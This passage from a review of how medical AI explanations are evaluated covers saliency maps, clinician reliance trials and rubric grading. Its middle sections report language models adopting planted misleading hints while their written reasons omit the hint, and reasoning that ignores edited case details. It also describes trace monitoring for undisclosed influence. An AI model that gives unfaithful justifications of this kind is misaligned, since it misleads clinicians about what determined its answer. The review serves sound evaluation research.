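| Plain gradient | 45% | −9% | 53% | 55% |
| Integrated gradients | −9% | −15% | 94% | 72% |
| LRP-ε | 25% | −54% | 96% | 91% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the inputs. Gumpfer and colleagues ranked the methods by their score on the condition where each did worst, because a hospital would choose one method and use it for every condition. LRP-ε with SIGN came first and ordinary LRP-ε came last, although ordinary LRP-ε had the best score for right bundle branch block. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one condition.

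The height of the signal explains much of this pattern. Several methods multiply the gradient by the input value or by its distance from a baseline, which gives tall spikes more weight. These methods do well when the spike is the relevant region but badly on the ST segment, which lies close to zero. The SIGN variants use only whether the signal is above or below zero, not its height.

The researchers say their scores measure plausibility and do not claim that they measure faithfulness. They did not alter the recordings to see how the output changed, because an altered ECG may not resemble any real heartbeat. Low coverage could therefore mean that the network ignores the region or that the method fails to show its importance. They argue that comparing methods is still informative. For the same ischaemia network and recordings, LRP-ε with SIGN assigned 64% of its attribution to the ST segment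 and ordinary LRP-ε assigned 5%, so the two cannot describe the network equally well.

That argument doesn't establish which method is wrong. If the ischaemia network relied on the spikes, the method that came last would be the more accurate one. Gumpfer's team nevertheless calls the SIGN variants more suitable for clinical use, a claim that would need support from faithfulness tests. The score also gives full credit for attribution at the right moment in any lead, although doctors usually look for ischaemia in the six chest leads.

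### Training a network to produce better maps

Developers can also train a network to produce better maps. In *IECG*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) used diagnostic rules, such as a PR interval longer than 200 milliseconds, to mark abnormal stretches of ECG automatically. They penalized the network when its attention fell outside those stretches. On 190 abnormal recordings that two cardiologists had marked by hand, the probability that an abnormal point received more attention than a normal one rose from 61% to 76%, while diagnostic AUROC stayed at 0.89.

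The network had the best insertion score of all the models tested, meaning it predicted well when given the highlighted parts first. But it had the worst deletion score, because it also predicted comparatively well after those parts were removed. Four other models with similar diagnostic AUROCs had better deletion scores. Nguyen and colleagues take the insertion result as confirmation that the highlighted regions are crucial to the predictions. The deletion result suggests that the network also gets much of the information it uses from other regions.

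In the brain scan study, Akter and colleagues trained a network with a reward for changing its Grad-CAM map in the same way as the scan when the scan was flipped or cropped. The reward did not take the tumour into account. They compared networks trained with and without it, keeping each patient's slices together when they divided the data.

| Measure | Without the reward | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
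| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hit rate | 27% | 36% |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11% | 18% |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved closer to the tumours, but one faithfulness result improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. Akter's team concludes that evaluators should report localization and faithfulness separately and not treat a gain in one as a gain in the other. The differences in the insertion and deletion tests were no larger than the variation between the five data splits, so the study could have missed a modest change in faithfulness in either direction.

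The results also do not show whether the rewarded network relied more on the tumour. A direct test would be to cover the tumour in every scan and compare how much each network's output changed. Both networks may have used other information. For pituitary tumours, both had an accuracy of at least 94%, but the brightest point was inside the tumour in only 7% of scans without the reward and 13% with it.

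### Who sets the standard

All of these scores are calculated as if the doctors' judgement were correct, but doctors disagree. Costa da Silva cites studies in which experienced pathologists disagreed on more than 20% of identical slides. In CheXlocalize, the radiologists' average overlap with the reference outlines was highest for enlarged hearts, at only 0.72, even though they had been told what to outline. A map that scores 0.70 on such a finding may be about as close to the reference as a second radiologist's outline would be. Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the radiologists for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, probably because their borders are vague. Evaluators should therefore report the agreement between doctors beside the map's score.

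The meaning of a score also depends on which region evaluators compare the map with. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* (2026) compares maps with the outline of the whole lungs. This can reveal when a network relies on something outside the lungs, but a map can score well without marking the diseased part.

For some models, medical knowledge does not establish which region of an image should matter. Doctors normally assess chronic kidney disease with blood and urine tests, but *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also trained networks to detect it in photographs of the retina. If such a network found a real but unknown sign of the disease, a map highlighting that sign would look as implausible as one highlighting a shortcut. To distinguish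 the two, evaluators would have to alter the feature, test the network on patients from other hospitals, and investigate whether the feature has a biological connection to the disease.

The explanations of most kidney disease models agree with medical knowledge too easily. In 122 of the 169 studies in the review, the model was meant to recognize existing disease. Explanations of such models often highlight creatinine, estimated kidney filtration or protein in the urine, which doctors use to diagnose and grade the disease. A kidney specialist would find such an explanation plausible but learn little from it, because the model's inputs already contained much of the answer.

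Only 16 of the 169 studies reported an explicit method of explanation. Eight of those used the same public dataset of 400 cases, so their agreement on which inputs are important is not independent confirmation. Suleiman and colleagues found no study that comprehensively tested whether clinicians consistently find its explanations accurate, understandable and useful. Two studies compared a model's performance with that of clinicians or with expert judgement, but neither used an explicit method of explanation.

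## Testing the reasons that language models give

A doctor who asks a language model about a patient gets a diagnosis and a written justification in the same reply. The model generates both word by word, and nothing in that process guarantees that the justification describes what determined the diagnosis, although it usually sounds right. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians to rate replies by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, to 30 questions that patients had posted online. In 450 ratings, the physicians flagged an invented fact once. Plausibility is therefore a poor guide to whether a justification describes what determined the answer, so evaluators have to change the question and see what happens to the reply.

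Consider an examination question about a newborn girl with a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium during pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, and gave DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, as the reason. An evaluator can test that reason in five ways:

1. Change a decisive finding, for example by making the heart normal. The answer should change, or the reasons should now rest on the other findings.
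2. Change an irrelevant detail, such as a few grams of birth weight. The answer and the reasons should stay the same.
3. Reword the question without changing its content. Again, the answer should stay the same.
4. Add a misleading hint that another answer is correct. The model should keep its answer, or else mention the hint among its reasons.
5. If the question includes an image, remove it. The model should no longer describe what the image shows.

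### Removing the findings that a model cites

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model named the clinical factors behind its answer, and the researchers then removed those factors one at a time and asked again. In a question about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer without the jaw and palate findings, but switched to a sign of a blocked intestine without the heart defect. Across all models and questions, removing a cited factor changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

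That figure needs a baseline, because a model's answer can also change for no good reason. The same study supplies one, since the researchers also reworded every question three times:

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited factor | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
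| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the case changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposed reason. Some of the factors that Bolla and colleagues count as decisive may therefore reflect only an unstable answer. One of the three rewordings of the newborn's case also changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, this time to a different chromosome disorder. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewordings, so some may have lost an important detail.

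An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The jaw, the palate and the heart defect all point to the same syndrome, so a doctor who had considered all three might well keep her diagnosis if one were missing. This may explain why removing a cited factor changed only 21% of correct answers but 40% of wrong ones, a result that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. They suspect that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But easy questions often contain several clues to the same answer, and a model that is unsure changes its answer more readily whatever is removed. Removing all the cited findings together would help distinguish these explanations.

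Afolabi and colleagues made a similar test stricter by requiring the models to copy the exact words from the question that supported each step of their reasoning. They then blanked out one quotation at a time on 100 MedQA questions, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They also report that wrong answers became right at a higher rate than right answers became wrong, which they take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But GPT-5 got 92 of the 100 questions right, so its rate of corrected answers is based on only eight questions. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points in all three models, so the removals spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected.

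### Changing a finding instead of removing it

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited questions instead of deleting parts of them. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

The researchers tested 14 models, most of them small or from before 2025, and could read the reasoning of 11. When they edited the severity, negation, age or sex in a question, the reasoning did not mention the new wording and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and a doctor might not comment on a changed age either. But the 72.9% also includes clearer failures such as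 the mountain sickness reply, whose reasoning concerns a condition that was no longer in the question.

Editing the reasoning itself provides stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues cut, reordered or altered the models' written steps and had the models continue from there, but accuracy barely changed. Asking for an answer without any reasoning did not lower accuracy either. The written steps apparently contributed little to these models' answers. Current models write much longer reasoning and may depend on it more.

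### Misleading hints

A hint avoids the problem of redundant clues, because the evaluator knows exactly what was added. Afolabi and colleagues appended a sentence such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to the 100 questions. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

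The explanation presents the user's answer as the result of clinical reasoning. This misstates where the answer came from, even if using a correct answer supplied by the user might be reasonable.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a much larger test, with 8,627 questions. They compared two kinds of hint, a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct and an invented clinical claim that supported the same option. The models included GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and two open models whose full reasoning trace (the working text a model generates before its reply) is available. On a subset of 1,153 questions, they measured whether the models' text mentioned the hint.

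| | DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after an invented claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Reply did not mention the claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Reply did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

GPT-5.4 was misled less often than the other two models, but a bare assertion still led it to the wrong option about half the time, usually without the reply mentioning the assertion. Among replies that did not mention the assertion, 61% gave the wrong option, compared with only 2% of those that did not mention the invented claim. An invented claim that went unmentioned had therefore usually not affected the answer. A doctor who sees only the reply cannot tell whether something it leaves out affected the answer.

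An assertion attributed to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than it did with no hint, while an assertion attributed to the patient increased this by only 4 points.

Reasoning traces mentioned the hint in 81% to 98% of cases, more often than replies did. Linzmayer and Elhadad therefore used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to detect answers that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 78% of them from the traces of gpt-oss-120b, but at most 32% from any model's replies. Those results relied on guidance that the researchers wrote after studying the same data, so performance on new cases could be lower. Companies generally withhold the full traces of their leading models, so hospitals using those models can generally check only the replies, which is less effective.

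Reasoning that never mentions a hint can still lead a model to the wrong answer after the hint is removed. The researchers took 40 of the smallest model's traces that never mentioned the hint but ended in the wrong answer. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the question without the hint, and had the model finish it 30 times. With traces from questions containing an invented claim, the likelihood of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace. With traces from bare assertions, this happened after about 72% of the text.

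All these hints were single sentences at the end of a multiple-choice question. The larger study took its questions from MedMisBench. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), which introduced this benchmark, notes that the misleading statements are synthetic and that clinicians reviewed only a sample of them. A wrong diagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note for years would be harder to recognize as a hint.

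### Reasons that refer to an image

The simplest way to test whether a model relies on an image is to withhold the image. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's audit, this barely changed LLaVA-RAD's answers. If such a model justifies its answer by describing the lungs, the answer can hardly have been based on that description.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, made the test more precise with a benchmark called MedGround-Bench, published in May 2026. They started from X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings, and turned each finding into a yes-or-no question. For each model, they then filtered the questions:

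1. Keep only questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Use an image generator to remove the finding from inside the box, and keep only cases where the model's answer changes.
3. Edit the rest of the image instead, and keep only cases where the answer stays the same.

This left 3,940 cases across six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families. In about half of them, the model reasoned step by step before answering. The contents of the box demonstrably affect the answer in each case, so a faithful explanation should point to the box. None of the 11 existing methods did so reliably. One had almost perfect recall, but apparently only because it marked nearly the entire image.

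Only 2.3% of questions passed the filter for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it answered directly, and 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a medical model based on it. The models may also have used the right region for some of the questions that were removed. They got some of the questions wrong, and the image generator may have left traces of a finding or disturbed the image in other ways. MedGround-Bench is therefore better suited to comparing explanation methods than to measuring how often a model relies on the right evidence.

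Xiong and colleagues also propose their own method, MedFocus, which can be applied to written reasoning. It blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the heart, and measures how much less likely each word of the model's original text becomes. An evaluator can then see whether a sentence about an enlarged heart depends on the part of the image that shows the heart. When models answered directly, the regions MedFocus chose overlapped with the experts' boxes by 38% on average, compared with 26% for the best of three existing methods that the researchers had tuned for the task.

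When models reasoned step by step, the researchers using MedFocus more often found that at least one region of the image mattered. They suggest that reasoning makes models engage more with the anatomy. But MedFocus adds up the drops in probability over all the words, so a longer text passes the fixed threshold more easily, even if each word depends no more on the image.

### Grading answers with physicians' rubrics

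HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses rubrics to grade free-text answers that multiple-choice tests cannot, such as a reply to a worried parent. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped build HealthBench, and it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria.

If a parent asks about a two-month-old with a fever, the rubric might give 10 points for advising immediate medical care and 5 for asking how the baby is feeding, and subtract 8 for recommending ibuprofen. A reply that advises immediate care and recommends ibuprofen, but doesn't ask about feeding, gets 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%. Another language model checks the replies against each criterion, because physicians could not grade so many.

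In April 2026 OpenAI added a harder test with 525 cases based on clinicians' own work. *HealthBench Professional* describes rubrics that three or more physicians wrote and revised together. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and a version set up for clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI designed the test and selected cases that were difficult for its own models.

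*InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison from November, ran newer models on the same cases. These are the scores of four of them by type of skill:

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 51.1 |
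| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |

Each of the ten highest-ranked models did best in the communication category. The categories contain different cases, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Still, a well-phrased reply is weak evidence that the decision behind it is equally good.

A rubric, unlike a multiple-choice score, can check whether a reply mentions the right considerations, but not whether they led to the recommendation. If a criterion rewards mentioning kidney function before suggesting a dose, a model gets the points even if it would have suggested the same dose for a patient with failing kidneys. To test this, the evaluator would have to change the patient's kidney function in the question and see whether the suggested dose changes.

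Rubrics can also miss plain errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single mistake, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, in otherwise unchanged replies. Clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered replies, and in 80% of reviews they concluded that the mistake would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the two versions most often got the same score. Counting a tie as half, HealthBench scored the original higher in 60% of pairs, and *HealthBench Professional*, which has only about two criteria per question, did hardly better than chance. Wrong doses and wrong numerical limits were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, because rubric writers cannot anticipate every number a model might get wrong.

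Farrow and colleagues then checked each claim against search results, using 380 pairs with tied scores. The check flagged more than three quarters of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the original replies.

### Agreement between graders

Researchers usually compare graders by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "criterion met" and "criterion not met". Perfect agreement scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5 at most. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) measured a macro-F1 of 0.71 between physicians and GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) found 0.70 for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.67 between physicians.

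The automatic graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, which is a modest standard. The comparison also covers only 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses in many conversations. In the sample that *Does the Citation Matter?* graded, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, and agreement on those could be higher or lower.

The choice of grader also affects the results. On the Chinese benchmark in *ClinConsensus* (2026), GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a grader trained to match physicians did, for all 11 models, and some models ranked differently under the two graders. *MeditronFO* reports that the difference between graders varies with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant cannot correct it. A hospital should compare two models' scores only if the same grader produced both.

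### From an examination score to one consultation

A high examination score shows that a model can usually apply medical knowledge when someone has already selected the relevant facts and one of the listed answers is correct. A low score is a good reason not to use a model. But *InclusionMed* excluded several knowledge tests because current models do too well on them for the scores to distinguish between models. It also found no suitable test of how well models help patients. Of the 338 tasks whose location it could determine, 318 were set in the United States.

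During a consultation, a doctor may include her own suspicion in what she types to the model. The hint experiments suggest that this can affect the answer more than the choice between two good models, especially if the suspicion appears to come from an authority. She can reduce this effect by describing the findings and asking for a diagnosis before mentioning what she thinks.

A clinician can test a model's explanation by repeating the question with the supposedly decisive finding reversed. If the model gives the same diagnosis and still cites the original finding, its explanation does not match the altered case. If the diagnosis and the reasons both change appropriately, she has some evidence that the finding influenced the diagnosis. She still has to judge whether it should have, because an explanation can accurately report the model's reason even when that reason is medically wrong.

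## Whether explanations help people judge a prediction

An explanation can describe a model faithfully without helping a doctor decide whether to believe the prediction. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to observe how people use it. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor overrides the advice |
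|---|---|---|
| Model right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose doctors use a model to look for bleeding in 200 brain scans, and the model is right about 160 of them. The doctors see the model's predictions alone in one session and with explanations in another.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
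| Right advice followed | 136 of 160 | 152 of 160 |
| Wrong advice followed | 24 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Under-reliance | 24 / 160 = 15% | 8 / 160 = 5% |
| Over-reliance | 24 / 40 = 60% | 34 / 40 = 85% |
| Correct final answers | 152 of 200 (76%) | 158 of 200 (79%) |

The explanation raised the doctors' accuracy by 3 percentage points but made them worse at noticing the model's errors. Their accuracy rose because they followed the model more often and it was usually right. In a group of patients for whom the model was right only half the time, doctors who behaved the same way would be right 62.5% of the time without the explanation and 55% with it.

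A doctor can also agree with a model without relying on it, because she might have reached the same answer herself. Suppose the doctors had recorded their own answers before seeing the prediction, and were right about 120 of the 160 scans that the model got right and 30 of the 40 that it got wrong. After seeing the prediction alone, they corrected 16 of the 40 mistakes they had made where the model was right, but abandoned 14 of their 30 correct answers where it was wrong. The prediction changed 30 diagnoses and raised accuracy by one percentage point, from 75% to 76%.

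Small average gains like this also occur in practice. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports on more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and ECG, who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 2 points on average after they saw the AI's answer. Appropriate reliance was well below 50%, and ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

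### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

It is much easier to ask doctors whether they trust a system than to count their errors. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, had 275 Spanish health professionals rate their trust in AI across 16 clinical scenarios. The scenarios varied in eight ways, such as whether the system explained itself and its stated accuracy. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on the ratings, compared with 0.71 for a familiar interface, 0.64 for agreement within the team and only 0.10 for stated accuracy.

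A less accurate system with a good explanation could therefore earn more trust than a more accurate one without. The size of the gap is uncertain because the effect of accuracy depends on how widely accuracy varied across the scenarios. Ríos-Díaz also attributes 80% of the total effect to "process" signals, such as explainability, and 20% to "outcome" signals, such as accuracy. But five of the eight signals were process signals, so they would have made up 62.5% of the total even if all eight had mattered equally. The study measured ratings, not decisions, so it cannot show whether the professionals would have followed wrong advice.

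*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) recorded both opinions and behaviour. Participants valued the explanations, and eye tracking showed that they spent more time on them and less on the shift plan they were supposed to check. Yet they accepted the AI's advice about as often with explanations as without, and were no more confident. The researchers suspect that participants took the explanations as reassurance and did not weigh them as evidence. They compare them to "placebic" explanations, which raise trust merely by being there. A larger study might still find a modest effect on acceptance.

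Surveys show that doctors expect a lot from explanations. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 64% of cardiologists reported high confidence in AI for treatment decisions, and 84% did so if the AI gave a rationale. The question did not specify how good the rationale was.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* notes that most evaluations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. The reviewers started with 274 papers on health care applications and kept 82. Of those they dropped, 84 had no user study, 39 did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 tested it on people without relevant knowledge, such as laypeople judging a breast cancer prediction. They also excluded 19 studies in which a person played the part of the AI. This keeps the explanations realistic but removes studies in which researchers could introduce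 the exact errors they wanted to test.

### Designing a test with clinicians

A sound study separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, and includes cases where the model is wrong:

1. Choose cases with a known diagnosis, including a fixed share that the model gets wrong.
2. Have clinicians judge cases alone, with the prediction, and with the prediction plus its explanation.
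3. Randomize the order of these conditions, and leave enough time between them for clinicians to forget the cases.
4. Record each diagnosis and the clinician's confidence in it.
5. Report the results separately for right and wrong predictions.

To measure what an explanation adds, a study has to compare how people do with the prediction alone and with the explanation as well. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. Comparing only the first and last figures would show a gain of 6 points, but the map itself added 0.8, which was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

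The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, as did the 116 clinicians in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023). Because people improve with practice, a gain in the last phase could come from having seen more cases.

If a study contains no wrong predictions, more deference to the model always looks like an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, and notes that people may respond differently to incorrect advice. Researchers also have to choose the share of errors carefully, because too few leave little to analyse and too many may teach participants to distrust a model that is more reliable in practice.

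Some researchers also test deliberately faulty explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* compared doctors' insulin doses in four conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with a reasonable explanation, and one with a faulty explanation. The recommendation alone barely improved accuracy, but a reasonable explanation improved it significantly. The faulty explanation is a useful control because if doctors follow the advice just as readily with it, they are probably not checking the reasons.

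### Jabbour's test of biased models

The best-known study of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), deliberately gave clinicians models with a hidden fault. It recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant saw descriptions and chest radiographs of up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be the cause.

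Six of the nine cases came with AI predictions, half of them from a biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, another of heart failure to anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third of COPD to anyone whose radiograph was blurred. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction. The maps for the biased models marked areas irrelevant to the disease, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

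Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not reliably help clinicians detect the fault in the biased models. With those models, clinicians who saw heat maps did about 2 points better than those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that interval, they would still have done worse than with no AI.

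One reason may be that a heat map marks an area without showing what about it affected the prediction, so a busy doctor may ignore an odd heat map. The result is therefore weak evidence about explanations that give reasons in words, which have since become common.

### Marked scans and under-reliance

A newer trial of marked images attracted attention in October 2026 because its main problem was people relying too little on the AI, rather than too much. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the trial from *The Lancet Digital Health*. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had already presented the same experiment as *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

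Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers (other physicians or medical trainees) looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They read every scan three times, in separate sessions and random order: without AI, with only the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus marks on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

With correct advice and marks on the scan, readers' odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who diagnoses 80% of scans correctly unaided would get about 88% right with this help. The increase combines the effects of the prediction and the marks, but Gaube and colleagues also report that the marks themselves reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Readers did not finish significantly faster, perhaps because they took time to check the marked spots.

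The researchers conclude that under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance, but this depends partly on how often the model is right. At 80% accuracy, readers have four chances to reject good advice for every chance to accept bad advice. In the invented example, under-reliance of 15% caused as many errors as over-reliance of 60%. Over-reliance could do more harm at a hospital whose patients are harder for the model to assess.

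Marks may also help more when the reader can check them directly. A radiologist can look for blood inside a circle marked on a scan, but a sonographer estimating the age of a fetus has no such simple check. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a model for this task that explains its estimates by comparison with typical example images. The model's predictions reduced clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant further improvement, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them.

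### Written reasons

Explanations in words are more persuasive than pictures. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured this with 623 people without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each person judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI was right about exactly ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the AI's output. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points:

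| Shown to participants | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Same, with a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Same, with written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written reasons had the best average only because the AI was right five times out of six. If the same effects held at other error rates, written reasons would give a worse average than the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

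An image classifier made the prediction, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons to support it, which helps to explain the result. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the text described the mole's mismatched halves, a standard warning sign. Such text can make a wrong prediction sound convincing, but it cannot reveal how the classifier went wrong. Written reasons also helped people more than the other explanations did when dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, so participants were evidently not judging its quality.

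Even an accurate explanation can mislead people. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, found that text explanations led to over-reliance. Participants did worse when only the prediction or only the explanation was correct than when both were right or both were wrong. When a wrong prediction came with a correct explanation, the true statements in the explanation persuaded them to agree. Developers who improve explanations without improving predictions may therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

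Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *npj Digital Medicine*, provide the best evidence in favour of written reasons. They tested different formats of language model output on radiology physicians. Step-by-step reasoning improved diagnostic accuracy by 7.2 percentage points over the answer alone and by 9.7 points over a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. That is plausible, since a specialist can compare each step with the image, but average accuracy could also rise because physicians follow good advice more often. Supporting the claim would require separate results for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

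### Expertise

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without help, the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when physicians saw only the prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw written reasons. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* states that clinicians did best without an explanation. They did on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 38 physicians saw each type of explanation, and together they saw about 96 wrong predictions.

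Wrong advice did not mislead the physicians as it had misled laypeople, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' experience. The difference may be partly because the physicians' accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas laypeople were right about 70% of the time unaided and so had much further to fall. The researchers warn against comparing the two groups directly. The written reasons did have one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better.

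In both groups, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion before deciding did worse than those who decided first. This finding applies with or without an explanation, and a hospital can easily act on it.

The next table compares how much explanations added to the bare prediction in the studies that allow the comparison.

| Study | Users | Explanation | Added accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
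| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary models | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | +1.5 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased models | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | About +2 (not significant) |
| Brain MRI study | Neurosurgeons | Saliency map | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues, AI right | Laypeople | Written reasons | +4.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, AI wrong | Laypeople | Written reasons | −6.5 |
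| Xu and colleagues, all cases | Primary care physicians | Written reasons | −8.1 (not significant) |
| Spitzer and colleagues, all cases | Radiology physicians | Step-by-step reasoning | +7.2 |

Heat maps seem to have little effect on clinicians' accuracy. Written reasons have larger effects, and whether they help or hurt laypeople's accuracy depends on whether the AI is right. The two results for physicians conflict. This might be because the radiology physicians were working in their own specialty and the primary care physicians were not, but the studies also differed in task and in how the text was produced.

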